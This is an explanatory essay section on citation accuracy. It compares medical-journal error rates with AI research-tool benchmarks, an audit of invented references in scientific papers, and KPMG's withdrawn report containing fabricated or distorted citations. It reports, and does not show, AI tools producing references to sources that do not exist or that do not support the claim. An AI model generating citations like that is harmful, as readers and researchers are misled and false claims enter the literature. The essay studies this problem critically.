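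Baethge and Jergas's average error rate of 16.9% comes from 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations. About half of the errors (8.0% of quotations) were major, meaning the source seriously conflicted with the claim or didn't support it at all. For example, one paper made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. Another 7.8% of quotations had minor errors, such as referring to 42 patients when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

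*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the total error rate at 25.4%. Their newer review allows for papers often citing the same reference more than once, and recalculating the older studies this way gives 17.0%. Medical writers haven't become more careful, as the error rate shows no trend over four decades.

Subtracting 16.9% from 100% gives an accuracy of about 83%, which happens to match Perplexity's July 2025 score on DeepResearch Bench. It would be a mistake to conclude that the two are equally careful, for several reasons:

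- Many of the medical studies count a secondary quotation as an error. If a paper cites a review for a figure that the review took from a trial, the figure is there on the page, and an AI benchmark would count the citation as supported. These made up 5.3% of quotations in the studies that reported them.
- People usually did the checking in the medical studies and could read the whole source, which an LLM judge may not be able to do.
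- A minor error in a medical study might be a pass, a fail or partial support in an AI benchmark.
- Most of the medical studies cover peer-reviewed articles in one field, while the benchmark covers web sources on all sorts of subjects.

A fair comparison of AI systems with human experts needs the same questions and the same judge for both. DeepScholar-Bench comes closest to this. On its fairly loose test of whether citations support claims, the researchers' own system matched the human experts, while OpenAI's 2025 product scored less than half as high.

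Doctors and scientists already work with journals where about one in twelve citations has a major error, so a reader who demands 99% accuracy from an AI system is setting a higher standard than medical journals meet.

### Invented references in scientific papers

When researchers paste AI-written references into their papers without checking them, the errors become part of the literature that other people and AI systems search. Zhao and colleagues measured one kind of error, references to papers that don't exist, in 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint sites (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. The method had three main steps:

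1. A program looked up each reference's title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found a match for 95.1%.
2. GPT-4o-mini set aside entries that weren't academic papers and corrected badly extracted titles. After a second lookup, 1.54% still had no match.
3. The program searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

Some real references fail all three steps because they are obscure or badly formatted, so the researchers didn't call every unmatched reference fake. They used the rate of unmatched references before language models came into wide use as a baseline and counted only the excess above it.

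By August 2025, the excess was between 0.2% and 0.4% of references on arXiv, bioRxiv and PubMed Central, and 1.9% on SSRN, which mainly hosts social science. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these collections gained about 146,932 invented references in 2025. That number is less precise than it looks, because it is projected from an estimated excess and the researchers can't identify the individual references.

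Language models are very likely the main cause. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more invented references (correlation 0.44). But the audit can't show whether those references came from a research assistant that searched the web or a chatbot that wrote them from memory. Zhao and colleagues note that the steepest rise began in mid-2024 and suggest that the arrival of AI search tools may explain it. Another team, quoted in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, points out that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a paper. That could explain a delay in PubMed Central, but not the similar timing on preprint sites, which post papers much sooner.

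The estimate is probably too low because the audit counts a made-up title as valid if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it. The audit can therefore miss the most widely cited fakes, which can also do the most damage. Tay warns that reviews may repeatedly summarize and cite one unreliable paper until it becomes part of a field's apparent consensus.

Existing checks catch few invented references. An estimated 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When bioRxiv preprints containing invented references were later published in journals, 85% of those references remained. arXiv now threatens a one-year ban for unchecked AI output such as invented sources, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. In the decision rule, the threat of a ban raises c for the author, who until recently faced almost no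 penalty for a bad reference.

Even SSRN's 1.9% is much smaller than the 8% of medical quotations with a major error. Real papers that don't support the claim they're cited for are probably a bigger problem than papers that don't exist, and they are harder to detect.

### Forty-five citations, five of them accurate

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined the report's 45 citations and published the results on 12 June 2026. Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI* reports that 5 citations pointed accurately to real sources, 28 cited a real source with a reworded title or made-up details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace.

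GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but other evidence supports its findings. UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG's report said about their use of AI, and KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* reports that the Financial Times also verified the errors.

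The cause of the errors is less certain. GPTZero blames careless use of an AI search tool, and the pattern of errors fits that explanation. But the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. The OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) treats AI as the established cause, but its summary is AI-generated.

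Checking all 45 citations at two minutes each would have taken KPMG an hour and a half. The report was public for more than seven months before GPTZero published its findings.

### Do more links help readers choose?

One argument for citing widely is that readers can choose which sources to read, whereas with a short list the assistant has mostly chosen for them. With many links, a doctor can open the clinical trial, a journalist can open the press release, and a sceptic can look for a source on the other side.

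The opposing argument is that too many links discourage checking. Most readers don't have four and a half hours to check every link, and a sentence followed by six links looks as though someone has already checked it.

The experiment by Ding and colleagues tests part of this, and its results don't fit the second argument well. People who saw five citations were no more trusting than people who saw one, and they were more likely to check at least one. However, moving the mouse over a citation counted as a check, which is easier to do when there are five. The answers were also at most three sentences long, so the result may not apply to a report with 137 links. The evidence that people trust citations without opening them is much stronger than the evidence that adding more citations makes people check less.

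That is still a problem for the first argument, because the benefits of choice go mainly to readers who check. With the figures used earlier, a reader who checks OpenAI's extra citations gains 0.14v, while one who trusts them loses 0.84v. About 86% of readers would have to check for the extra citations to do more good than harm overall, but the studies of ordinary users found checking rates of 10% or less. The real loss may be smaller, since many people who don't open a source never use the claim either. Gemini's extra citations slightly help both kinds of reader.

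Extra links are worth including when they are accurate enough to trust or when readers are likely to check them. A report could also attach one or two well-checked sources to each important claim, with the supporting extract, and list the rest as further reading. Readers wouldn't rely on that list as proof, so a weak entry would do little harm.

Readers who are short of time can do what the peer reviewers did and start with the claims they plan to use. Picking links at random works better for judging a whole report. Opening ten takes about 20 minutes. If 81% of the report's citations are good, the chance that at least one of the ten will be bad is 88%, compared with 40% if 95% are good.
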